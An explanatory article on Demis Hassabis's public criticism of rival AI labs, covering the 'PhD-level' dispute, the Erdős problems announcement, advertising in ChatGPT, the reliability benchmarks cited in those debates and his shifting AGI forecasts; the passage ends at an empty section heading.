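# Demis Hassabis's public criticism of rival AI labs

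## Who Hassabis is and what he has said about rival labs

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026, first as an independent company and then as part of Google. In 2025 and 2026 he publicly criticised rival AI companies several times, most often OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He objected to claims that current models have "PhD-level" intelligence, to the way OpenAI announced mathematical results and, more mildly, to its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

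### Career and roles

Hassabis played chess seriously as a child, and he says in the interview in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that it got him thinking about thinking, which led to his interest in AI. He says there that DeepMind's mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in 2014, for about $500 million according to Fortune and $650 million according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the lab. Meta had offered more, but Hassabis says he cared most about speeding up the research, and Google had the computing power. The lab's best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had posed about fifty years earlier. DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known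 to science and put the results in a free database. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become the unit's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic.

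Hassabis made every remark in the table below before the reshuffle, as chief executive of a lab whose main product competes directly with ChatGPT.

### The rivalry with OpenAI

OpenAI exists partly because of DeepMind. According to Fortune, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Elon Musk so much that he started OpenAI as a rival lab with Sam Altman, who now runs it. Hassabis partly credits AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and says that OpenAI's founders watched the match. The acquisition fits the dates better, since OpenAI launched in December 2015, three months before the match.

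For some years, DeepMind and OpenAI favored different methods. DeepMind's early successes came from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, while OpenAI focused on language models, which learn by predicting text. In the history on 虎嗅网, a writer who works at a Chinese AI lab argues that Hassabis underrated language models. OpenAI reached the public first, releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Google then rushed to release a competing chatbot, Bard, whose poor start contributed to a fall of more than $100 billion in the company's market value.

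In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He told Fortune this was partly because even Google did not have enough computing power for two separate attempts at a leading model. The new lab built Gemini and had largely caught up by the end of 2025. The launch of Gemini 3 led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red", and in February 2026 Fortune reported that Gemini was quickly taking users from OpenAI.

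That advantage did not last. By the August reshuffle, according to Nolan, the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was well behind its June launch target. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, announced his departure on the day of the reshuffle. Alphabet's shares fell about 5%.

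Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nolan reported that Hassabis, in his August note to staff, had pointed to Google's next generation, Gemini 4, which the company had not yet released.

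### Two terms in the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches human ability across the full range of mental tasks, though some companies define it more strictly than others. Hassabis uses a strict definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to a Chinese report on his forecasts, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

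A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Labs rely on benchmarks when they announce a model because scores are easy to state and compare. But a model can score well on hard questions and still fail oddly at other tasks, and those failures count under Hassabis's definition of AGI. Two people can therefore agree on every published score and still disagree about whether a model is anywhere near AGI. Much of the dispute between Hassabis and his competitors is a disagreement of this kind.

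### The remarks

Hassabis has criticised his competitors on three subjects: what their models can do, how they announce results, and how they pay for their products.

Hassabis's best-known remark about what models can do came at the All-In Summit, a conference run by a business podcast. Futurism quotes him calling it "nonsense" to describe today's systems as "PhD intelligences", a phrase he attributed to "some of our competitors". He named nobody, though Altman had compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert a month before. Shortform's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age* (2025) summarises the same session, which the podcast released on 12 September 2025. In January 2026, he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026).

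His complaints about announcements concern mathematics. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Only Google had officially entered, and the organisers certified its result, but OpenAI published first (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Hassabis then wrote, in a post that Willison reproduces, that Google had waited because the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to do so. He was blunter in October 2025, when the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck announced that GPT-5 had helped find solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Hassabis replied on X, "This is embarrassing" (Heaven, *How social media encourages the worst of AI boosterism*).

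The mildest of these remarks was about advertising. After OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would begin testing ads in ChatGPT, Hassabis said he was "a little bit surprised" that it had moved so fast, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads* reports that he made much the same comment that week in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath.

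| Date | Venue | Target | Did he name it? | Substance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Post on X | OpenAI, by implication | No | Google held back its Olympiad result until the organisers had verified it | Willison |
| 12 September 2025 (episode date) | All-In Summit | "Some of our competitors" | No | Current models are not "PhD intelligences" | Futurism |
| About 17 October 2025 | Reply on X | OpenAI | Yes, by replying to its researcher | The announcement about the Erdős problems was "embarrassing" | Heaven |
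| January 2026 | Davos | Labs that expect AGI very soon, by implication | No | Current systems are "nowhere near" AGI | Fortune |
| 21 January 2026 | Axios House, Davos | OpenAI | Yes | Surprise that ChatGPT took advertising so early | Axios |

Hassabis gives many interviews, so this list includes only the remarks that drew the most attention. In the rows marked "by implication", the target is inferred from the timing. That inference is strong for the Olympiad post, since OpenAI had just published its own result, but weaker for the Davos remark about AGI, which covered every current system, including Gemini. That week Hassabis forecast that AGI was still five to ten years away, and Axios contrasted this with forecasts by peers at OpenAI and Anthropic that it could come as early as 2026 or 2027. He gave the same verdict on current systems at a summit in New Delhi in February, again about the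 whole field.

### Since August 2026

None of Hassabis's known statements since the reshuffle clearly belongs in the table. In Dublin on 14 October, he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots" and said that worse could follow within a year or two if security did not improve (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). His warning was about the technology rather than any particular company.

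Hassabis came closer in an interview with the Wall Street Journal the same month, when he put AGI two to three years away. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports this forecast. It contradicts Brockman, because if AGI was still two years off in October, OpenAI had not reached it in September. But Hassabis does not seem to have answered Brockman directly, and the two men may well mean different things by "AGI".

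Hassabis has also shortened his own forecast for AGI. In January 2026 he said it was five to ten years away. By April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻. When he expressed scepticism about rivals' claims in 2025 and early 2026, he therefore held a view of the future that he has since revised sharply towards theirs. His earlier remarks may still be right about the models of the time, but they can't be taken as his opinion of the models of late 2026.

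### The conflict of interest

Every remark in the table favours Hassabis's employer, and in each case it is easy to see how.

Hassabis's claims about intelligence can make a rival less appealing if they lead customers and investors to doubt that its model is like an expert with a doctorate. His broader claim, that today's systems are far from AGI, covers Gemini as well, but it still suits Google. Hassabis told Fortune that his lab had the deepest and broadest research bench in the industry, and he pointed to its image, video and world models as well as its language models. If AGI needs further breakthroughs, a lab with that range is better placed than one that has concentrated on chatbots.

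Careful announcements are also part of what Google sells. In the same interview, Hassabis said DeepMind had always brought scientific rigour to its work, and predicted that the market would reward reliability because banks, insurers and health companies will want guarantees about the systems they buy. Publicly rebuking a careless competitor supports that pitch. Google also had a more immediate motive in July 2025, since OpenAI had got the first headlines for a result that both labs had achieved.

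The interest is plainest with advertising. Google's search business runs on it, and Hassabis has said that commercial success is what lets the company fund research and give away tools like AlphaFold. A chatbot inside such a company can go without advertisements for a long time. OpenAI has no search business to carry ChatGPT's costs. When Hassabis told Axios that his team felt no "immediate pressure" to decide, he was describing a financial advantage at least as much as a principle. (He also said in that interview that there was nothing wrong with advertising, which had paid for much of the consumer internet.)

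Hassabis's interest in the matter does not show that he was wrong, and in the Erdős episode he was right. According to Marcus, mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours because GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature and had not produced new ones. Bubeck began to backtrack the next day, and another OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, deleted a post that made the same claim as Bubeck, as The Decoder reported. Anyone with access to the published papers could check the point without relying on Hassabis.

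The harder a remark is for outsiders to check, the more Hassabis's position should count against it. His position hardly matters for the Erdős complaint, which is easy to check. It matters more for his remark about "PhD intelligences", because part of the disagreement is over what the phrase means, and a speaker can choose the meaning that suits him. It matters most for his remarks on advertising, because he gave a judgement about what users will come to trust and stated Google's plans, which Google can change.

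OpenAI's statements also need to be read with its commercial interests in mind. Brockman stated his belief about AGI at a press briefing for a new product, and OpenAI will earn money from the advertisers it says will not influence ChatGPT's answers.

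## Whether AI models have "PhD-level" intelligence

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". Tangermann reports in the Futurism article *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* that OpenAI backed this up with a selection of benchmark scores and argued that the model was more useful for real-world queries than its predecessors. The phrase "PhD-level" comes from standard benchmarks such as GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions usually take years of training in the subject to answer. But Altman's claim of expertise in anything went well beyond what any such score could support.

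GPT-5 was also a smaller step than the slogan suggested. Later that month, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps.

### What Hassabis said

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, the host, David Friedberg, asked Hassabis what current systems lacked and whether he rejected the view of "Dario, Sam, others" that AGI was a few years away. In The Singju Post's transcript, Hassabis calls the label "PhD intelligences" "a nonsense" and immediately grants that models "have some capabilities that are PhD level", but objects that they are not capable in general. OpenAI is the most likely target of the remark, though Friedberg had also just mentioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

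Hassabis argued that a general intelligence should perform at PhD level across the board. Today's chatbots lack that consistency, he said, because they can make mistakes in high-school maths or simple counting when a user poses a question in a certain way. In his view, a true AGI system could not make such mistakes.

He then named two other gaps. One is continual learning, since nobody can teach a finished model something new or adjust its behaviour while it is in use. The other is originality. He said a model might prove a conjecture that a person gives it, but could not yet come up with a new one. He allowed that simply making models larger might close the gaps, but he bet that AGI needed one or two further breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. When Friedberg asked whether improvement was flattening out, Hassabis said his lab still saw a huge rate of progress.

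The argument mixes two standards. Hassabis defines AGI as requiring competence across the board, but a chemist can earn a PhD while knowing nothing about medieval law. Narrowness is therefore a good objection to Altman's "in anything" but a poor one to "PhD-level" in a particular subject. The point about consistency is stronger, because a chemist can still count when somebody rewords the question, so a customer who hears "PhD-level" will reasonably assume that the model gets easy things right.

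Futurism's headline accused OpenAI of lying, though Hassabis had neither named the company nor accused anyone of dishonesty. Tangermann also points out, as Hassabis did not, that Google's own Gemini 2.5 had much the same problems as GPT-5. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"* misread his remark about wording as a lesson in writing better prompts. He was describing a defect in the model, and a model has that defect if a right answer depends on the user finding the right wording.

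### The case for the rivals

The best case for calling AI models "PhD-level" allows for inconsistency. Expert work is useful even from a model that only sometimes produces it, provided someone can check it. And if progress is fast, this year's failures don't reliably predict next year's.

Amodei argued along these lines in January 2026, when he and Hassabis shared a stage at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that some of Anthropic's engineers had stopped writing code and now only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job end to end. Labs would then use those models to build the next ones faster, and repeat the process. Amodei conceded that chips and training time would slow this down, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer than a few years. Customers were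 also evidently paying for a lot of work from models that, by Hassabis's account, could still make simple counting mistakes. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025.

Hassabis accepted a fair amount of this. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because the output is verifiable. In the natural sciences, checking whether a predicted compound works may require an experiment, which takes time however good the model is. He thought coming up with the question or the theory was much harder still. He said "one or two missing ingredients" might remain, and that nobody yet knew whether the loop could run without a human in it.

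Hassabis and Amodei largely agreed about what models could already do, but disagreed about how far success at tasks with checkable results would carry over to everything else. Neither advocated faster progress, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and wished they had five to ten years.

Hassabis gave a longer list of gaps in a talk later that week, which Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. The list still included continual learning, and added learning from only a few examples, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Hassabis says continual learning "has not been cracked yet". Kahn also reports Altman's very different view that AI is already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence.

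### Peak performance and reliable performance

The dispute over the label is about which measure of performance a buyer should look at. "PhD-level" describes a model at its best, but Hassabis was criticizing how poorly a model can do on easy questions. Labs have published many scores for peak performance and few that measure these failures.

In November 2026 a team at Google, most of them from Google DeepMind, released a benchmark of the second kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media, identified the basic skills involved, and wrote new questions to test each skill. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, an ordinary person could solve it without expertise, and a failure would look absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to get it wrong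 at least once in four tries. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them; the answer is four. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family consists of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

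Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

A small error rate, compounded over repeated attempts, explains much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore needn't mean the model has an additional weakness, but it is still the figure that matters to a company that wants to run the same job thousands of times without a person watching.

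The exam probably understates how well models do on everyday easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong. They also counted a task as "elementary" if a majority of people can complete it, so people would presumably get some questions wrong too. However, the five models they used to select questions, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were older than the model that scored highest.

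The top-scoring model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%, Faisal reports. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no Google model led the ranking, which makes it hard to dismiss the exam as Google favoring its own models. The result supports Hassabis's general point, because even the best model available still fails questions that most people find easy. But it gives him no grounds for singling out OpenAI, whose model was the most consistent of those tested.

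The kind of mistake models make has also changed. In 2025, Hassabis cited errors in maths and counting. In the exam, 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped far less than it did with text and symbols. People may no longer outperform models even on text-only trick questions. SimpleBench, a benchmark of more than 200 such questions, has a human baseline of 83.7%, from only nine participants. Its makers have crossed out a statement on their website that people beat every model they had tested.

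Models do well on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about how objects were placed relative to one another, and GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2%. The gap was wider on questions about whether a distance met a threshold, where people scored 71.3% and the model scored 85.6%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a model that outscores people at judging distances but miscounts coffee mugs is a good example of the unevenness Hassabis had in mind.

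### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

The evidence for fast progress comes largely from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

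Even people who follow these numbers professionally have guessed low. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Individual estimates are noisy, though. The one that changed Cotra's mind was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

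Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, which suggests far more ability than that of a chatbot that makes mistakes in arithmetic. But the definition requires success only half the time. A contractor who finished only half of their three-day jobs would soon lose their clients, though one who charged very little, and whose failures an automatic check caught immediately, might do well. The same measurement can therefore support either side, depending on whether the buyer has such a check.

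The models do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation that a specialist would want to use is fairly close to what a doctoral student does, and closer than answering exam questions. Two tasks are limited evidence, and Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on work that is hard to score. But Hassabis described this weakness at Davos, and the models still had it ten months later.

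Amodei's loop has also gained support since January, when it was mostly a prediction. By November, METR had evidence that part of it was running. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of it was open to several interpretations, so outsiders can treat "twice" only as a rough figure.

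### The Einstein test

Neither exam scores nor time horizons measure originality, and Hassabis has proposed a test for it. At the All-In Summit, he suggested giving an AI system only the knowledge available in 1901 and seeing whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. If it could, he said, "perhaps we're nearing an AGI". He also said that AlphaGo had found Go strategies nobody had seen before, but that no AI system at the time could invent a game as elegant as Go.

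Accounts of the Einstein test differ. In Kanchwala's version, the cutoff is 1911 and the system must derive general relativity. 程 (2026) keeps the 1901 cutoff in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article about Hassabis changing his position on AGI, but requires the system to produce all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers. The article dates the proposal to February 2026, five months after Hassabis had described it on stage. The test is therefore more of a thought experiment than a fixed procedure, and it would be awkward to run. Researchers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

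The test is far too strict as a standard for "PhD-level" intelligence, since hardly any physicist with a doctorate in 1905 would have passed it. It is fairer as a sign of AGI, which is how Hassabis uses it. The test also helps explain why the open conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026 don't settle the matter for him. People had posed those problems, and he had already conceded that a model might prove a conjecture it is given. A doctorate falls between proving a given conjecture and passing the test, because it requires an original contribution, but usually a modest one.

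### Text, code and the physical world

Hassabis raised another doubt in June 2026, at an advertising festival in Cannes. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor asked him whether models like Anthropic's Mythos, which might soon be able to improve themselves, could lead to AGI, or whether AGI needed a system that also handles images and video, as Gemini does. Hassabis replied that a complete AGI system would need to understand the physical world, and that robots and smart glasses clearly need this ability. Albergotti said he would take that as a "no". AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports the exchange in Chinese.

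The article goes further and presents Hassabis as doubting that models built on text and code alone can lead to AGI. That is a reasonable reading, but he put it less bluntly, and in the same answer he said that his lab was investing heavily in coding and pursuing several routes at once. The contrast with competitors is also weaker than it sounds, because their leading models accept images too. If Google's broader research had given it a clear lead in understanding camera images, that lead would probably have shown on Humanity's First Exam, where most of the errors were visual, but OpenAI's model came first.

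### How his forecast moved

The table converts Hassabis's shortening forecasts for AGI to dates so that they are easier to compare. The exception is 2030, plus or minus a year, a date he gave himself in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published in June.

| When | Forecast | Dates implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | The Singju Post |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | World Economic Forum |
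| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 (published) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Kanchwala |

The early end of Hassabis's range has moved by only two or three years, while the late end has moved by six or seven. He always thought AGI might arrive around 2030, but he no longer thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. The January forecast was slightly inconsistent, because Kahn reports that Hassabis also gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, which would put half the probability before his five-to-ten-year window opened.

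At Stanford he attributed part of the change to AI agents becoming useful that year and to several developments coming together sooner than he had expected. In the same talk he complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements, and suggested that some of the messaging might have ulterior motives, such as raising money. He named nobody, but the suggestion about motives comes closer to questioning his competitors' honesty than anything he said about "PhD intelligences".

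In the October interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal, Hassabis maintained his objections to current models. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), he still thinks that AGI, unlike these models, will have to reason consistently and produce original ideas. He had named both gaps at the All-In Summit thirteen months earlier, but he now expects them to close sooner.

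## Scientific method and hype in announcing results

Hassabis criticized hype well before he dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences". In April 2024 he warned that "hype" and "grifting" had come into AI along with investors' money and threatened scientific progress (Sloan, *Is AI the new crypto?*, 2024). That October he said AI might be "overhyped in the near term" because of ChatGPT's success (Axios, *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, 2024).

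### What Hassabis means by working scientifically

Hassabis gives his fullest account of the alternative to hype in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The interviewer, James Manyika, is a senior Google executive, and he didn't press Hassabis on Google's own conduct. Hassabis says he works best by coming up with hypotheses about the world and experiments that could prove or disprove them. For AI, he says, this means being "extremely rigorous and careful" in tests and in claims about what a system can do. He also wants researchers to use the same method to study AI's limits and risks, and to design safeguards based on what they learn.

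Hassabis contrasts this with "a more hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later". He agrees that the hacker approach has its place and is "amazing for progress", but thinks AI is too consequential for it.

Hassabis names no rival in that interview. He came closer to doing so in an interview that CMSWire published, after Kantrowitz told him that Altman wished everybody could agree that the world had already "whooshed by" AGI. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied, adding that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He was objecting to the use of a word, not to how OpenAI tests or announces anything. The contrast between a scientific DeepMind and its hype-driven competitors comes from several remarks like these, and Hassabis doesn't seem to have set it out in one place.

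In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview for the Nobel Prize website, Hassabis said it made sense to fund expensive research privately as long as the researchers stayed true to the scientific method, which he felt Google DeepMind did. In *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, Dubach quotes him telling the interviewer Cleo Abram that he would have liked to approach the last stages of AGI "in a CERN-like way", referring to the European particle physics laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer. He said DeepMind had systems roughly equal to ChatGPT at the time and chose not to release them.

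In the same conversation, Hassabis also made much of the opposing case. He said the race has brought very fast progress, and the public now gets AI that is perhaps three to six months behind what the labs have. People also have time to get used to the technology before it changes more. A lab that didn't release its chatbot would not have provided these benefits.

The disagreement over announcements is about who checks a result, and whether they do so before or after the public hears of it. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, both labs' models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former Olympiad medallists, not the organisers, graded OpenAI's proofs. Nobody has overturned OpenAI's score, so Hassabis's complaint there was about procedure and courtesy, whereas his complaint three months later was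 about a false claim.

### The Erdős announcement of October 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. He listed them on a website and marked each one "open" or "solved". "Open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts 111 problems that moved from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were already years old.

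Mehtaab Sawhney, another mathematician, tried one of the problems on ChatGPT, which found a paper that solved it. He contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university to work at OpenAI. Together they found old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American.

OpenAI's first public account of this work was accurate. Bubeck posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years before. (eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) dates the post to 12 October and Bubeck dates it to the 11th, possibly because of time zones.) Sellke followed with ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then dropped the words "listed as" and wrote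 that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. Bubeck also announced the ten solutions on Friday 17 October, without his earlier caveat.

Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he personally hadn't known about. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards".

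Accounts differ on whose post drew Hassabis's "This is embarrassing". Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, implies it was Weil's. But Heaven states that Hassabis was replying to Bubeck, and Marcus also links the remark to Bubeck's post, so it was probably Bubeck's. Both men had made the same mistake, but Bubeck had less excuse because he had described the work correctly less than a week earlier.

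Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* reports that Weil deleted his post and said he had misunderstood Sellke's. That is plausible, since anyone who doesn't know how Bloom runs his site could easily misread "listed as open". But Sellke worked for the same company, so Weil could have asked him.

Bubeck also deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood it. Marcus said nobody he knew believed that explanation. In a longer post, Bubeck then apologised for the "unnecessary confusion" and pointed back to his first message, which he called tongue-in-cheek. That message is good evidence that he never meant to hide where the solutions came from. It also shows that he knew where they came from, which is why The Decoder criticised him for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

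### Finding a proof and producing one

Bubeck said in his defence that he had been excited about literature search all along, because tools like GPT-5 help researchers find and connect existing results. Bloom agreed about the value of search. He called the model's ability "useful and impressive enough" and saw no need to describe it as something else.

The ability is useful because mathematics is badly indexed. Erdős scattered his problems across more than 1,500 papers. Sawhney and Sellke write in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that people have wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that somebody had already solved. A keyword search often fails here, because the paper with the answer may use different terms and never mention Erdős. The searcher has to recognise that a theorem about one thing settles a question about another. Olson (2025) wrote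 in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". This undersells the work, about as badly as Weil oversold it, because even Bloom, who maintained the catalogue, had missed these papers.

When a model finds an old proof, a person had the idea and a referee has usually checked the argument. The find is evidence of how well the model reads, but very weak evidence about unsolved problems, for which there is no paper to find. Weil's version implied that GPT-5 could go on to solve more open problems, when the actual result implied that it could keep finding old solutions until the forgotten papers ran out.

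In their chapter a month after the row, Sawhney and Sellke accurately described the result as "locating previously published solutions". They also listed partial progress on ten problems, not eleven.

### Google DeepMind's study of the same problems

In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind published its own attempt on Bloom's list, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026). The team ran Gemini on 700 problems marked "open". Gemini checked its own candidate answers to discard most of the bad ones, and human experts then judged whether the rest were correct and new. The team ended up with answers to 13 problems. Five were apparently new solutions that Gemini found on its own, and the other eight were already in the literature.

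A week after first publishing, Feng and colleagues reclassified one of their new solutions, to problem 935, as an independent rediscovery, leaving five new ones. By August, Quanta Magazine counted four new solutions and nine old ones. The team also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without anyone noticing the source.

One member of the team, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, had already learned this from his own mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 he posted what he believed was the first proof by an AI, working alone, of an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now fallen for this twice. He had qualified his claim with "to the best of our knowledge", and he found out he was wrong because he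 had posted it in public. Announcing a result before checking it can work tolerably well on a forum of specialists who expect to correct each other, but it works much worse when the person posting is a vice president of a company that is raising billions of dollars.

Using Weil's wording, Google could have announced solutions to 13 open problems. Feng and colleagues instead separated the new solutions from the old in their abstract, called the new ones "seemingly novel", and concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This is the best evidence that Google followed the standards Hassabis advocated, though everyone in the field had seen his competitors humiliated over such a claim three months earlier.

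The DeepMind team also reported how many problems it had tried. Weil's post gave ten successes but no total, so readers couldn't judge the success rate. Later studies gave totals as well. In May 2026, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. Bloom then helped the research group Epoch AI build a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He picked 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. A model has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

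| Study | System | Problems tried | New solutions | Already in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, January 2026 | Gemini | 700 | 5 (4 by Quanta Magazine's count) | 8 (9 by Quanta Magazine's count) |
| Second DeepMind team, May 2026 | DeepMind's agent | 353 | 9 | None reported |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | None reported |

The rows show that most attempts fail even with good models, which a list of successes would not show. They aren't a ranking, because Bloom chose his 68 problems to be hard.

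### What OpenAI's models did next

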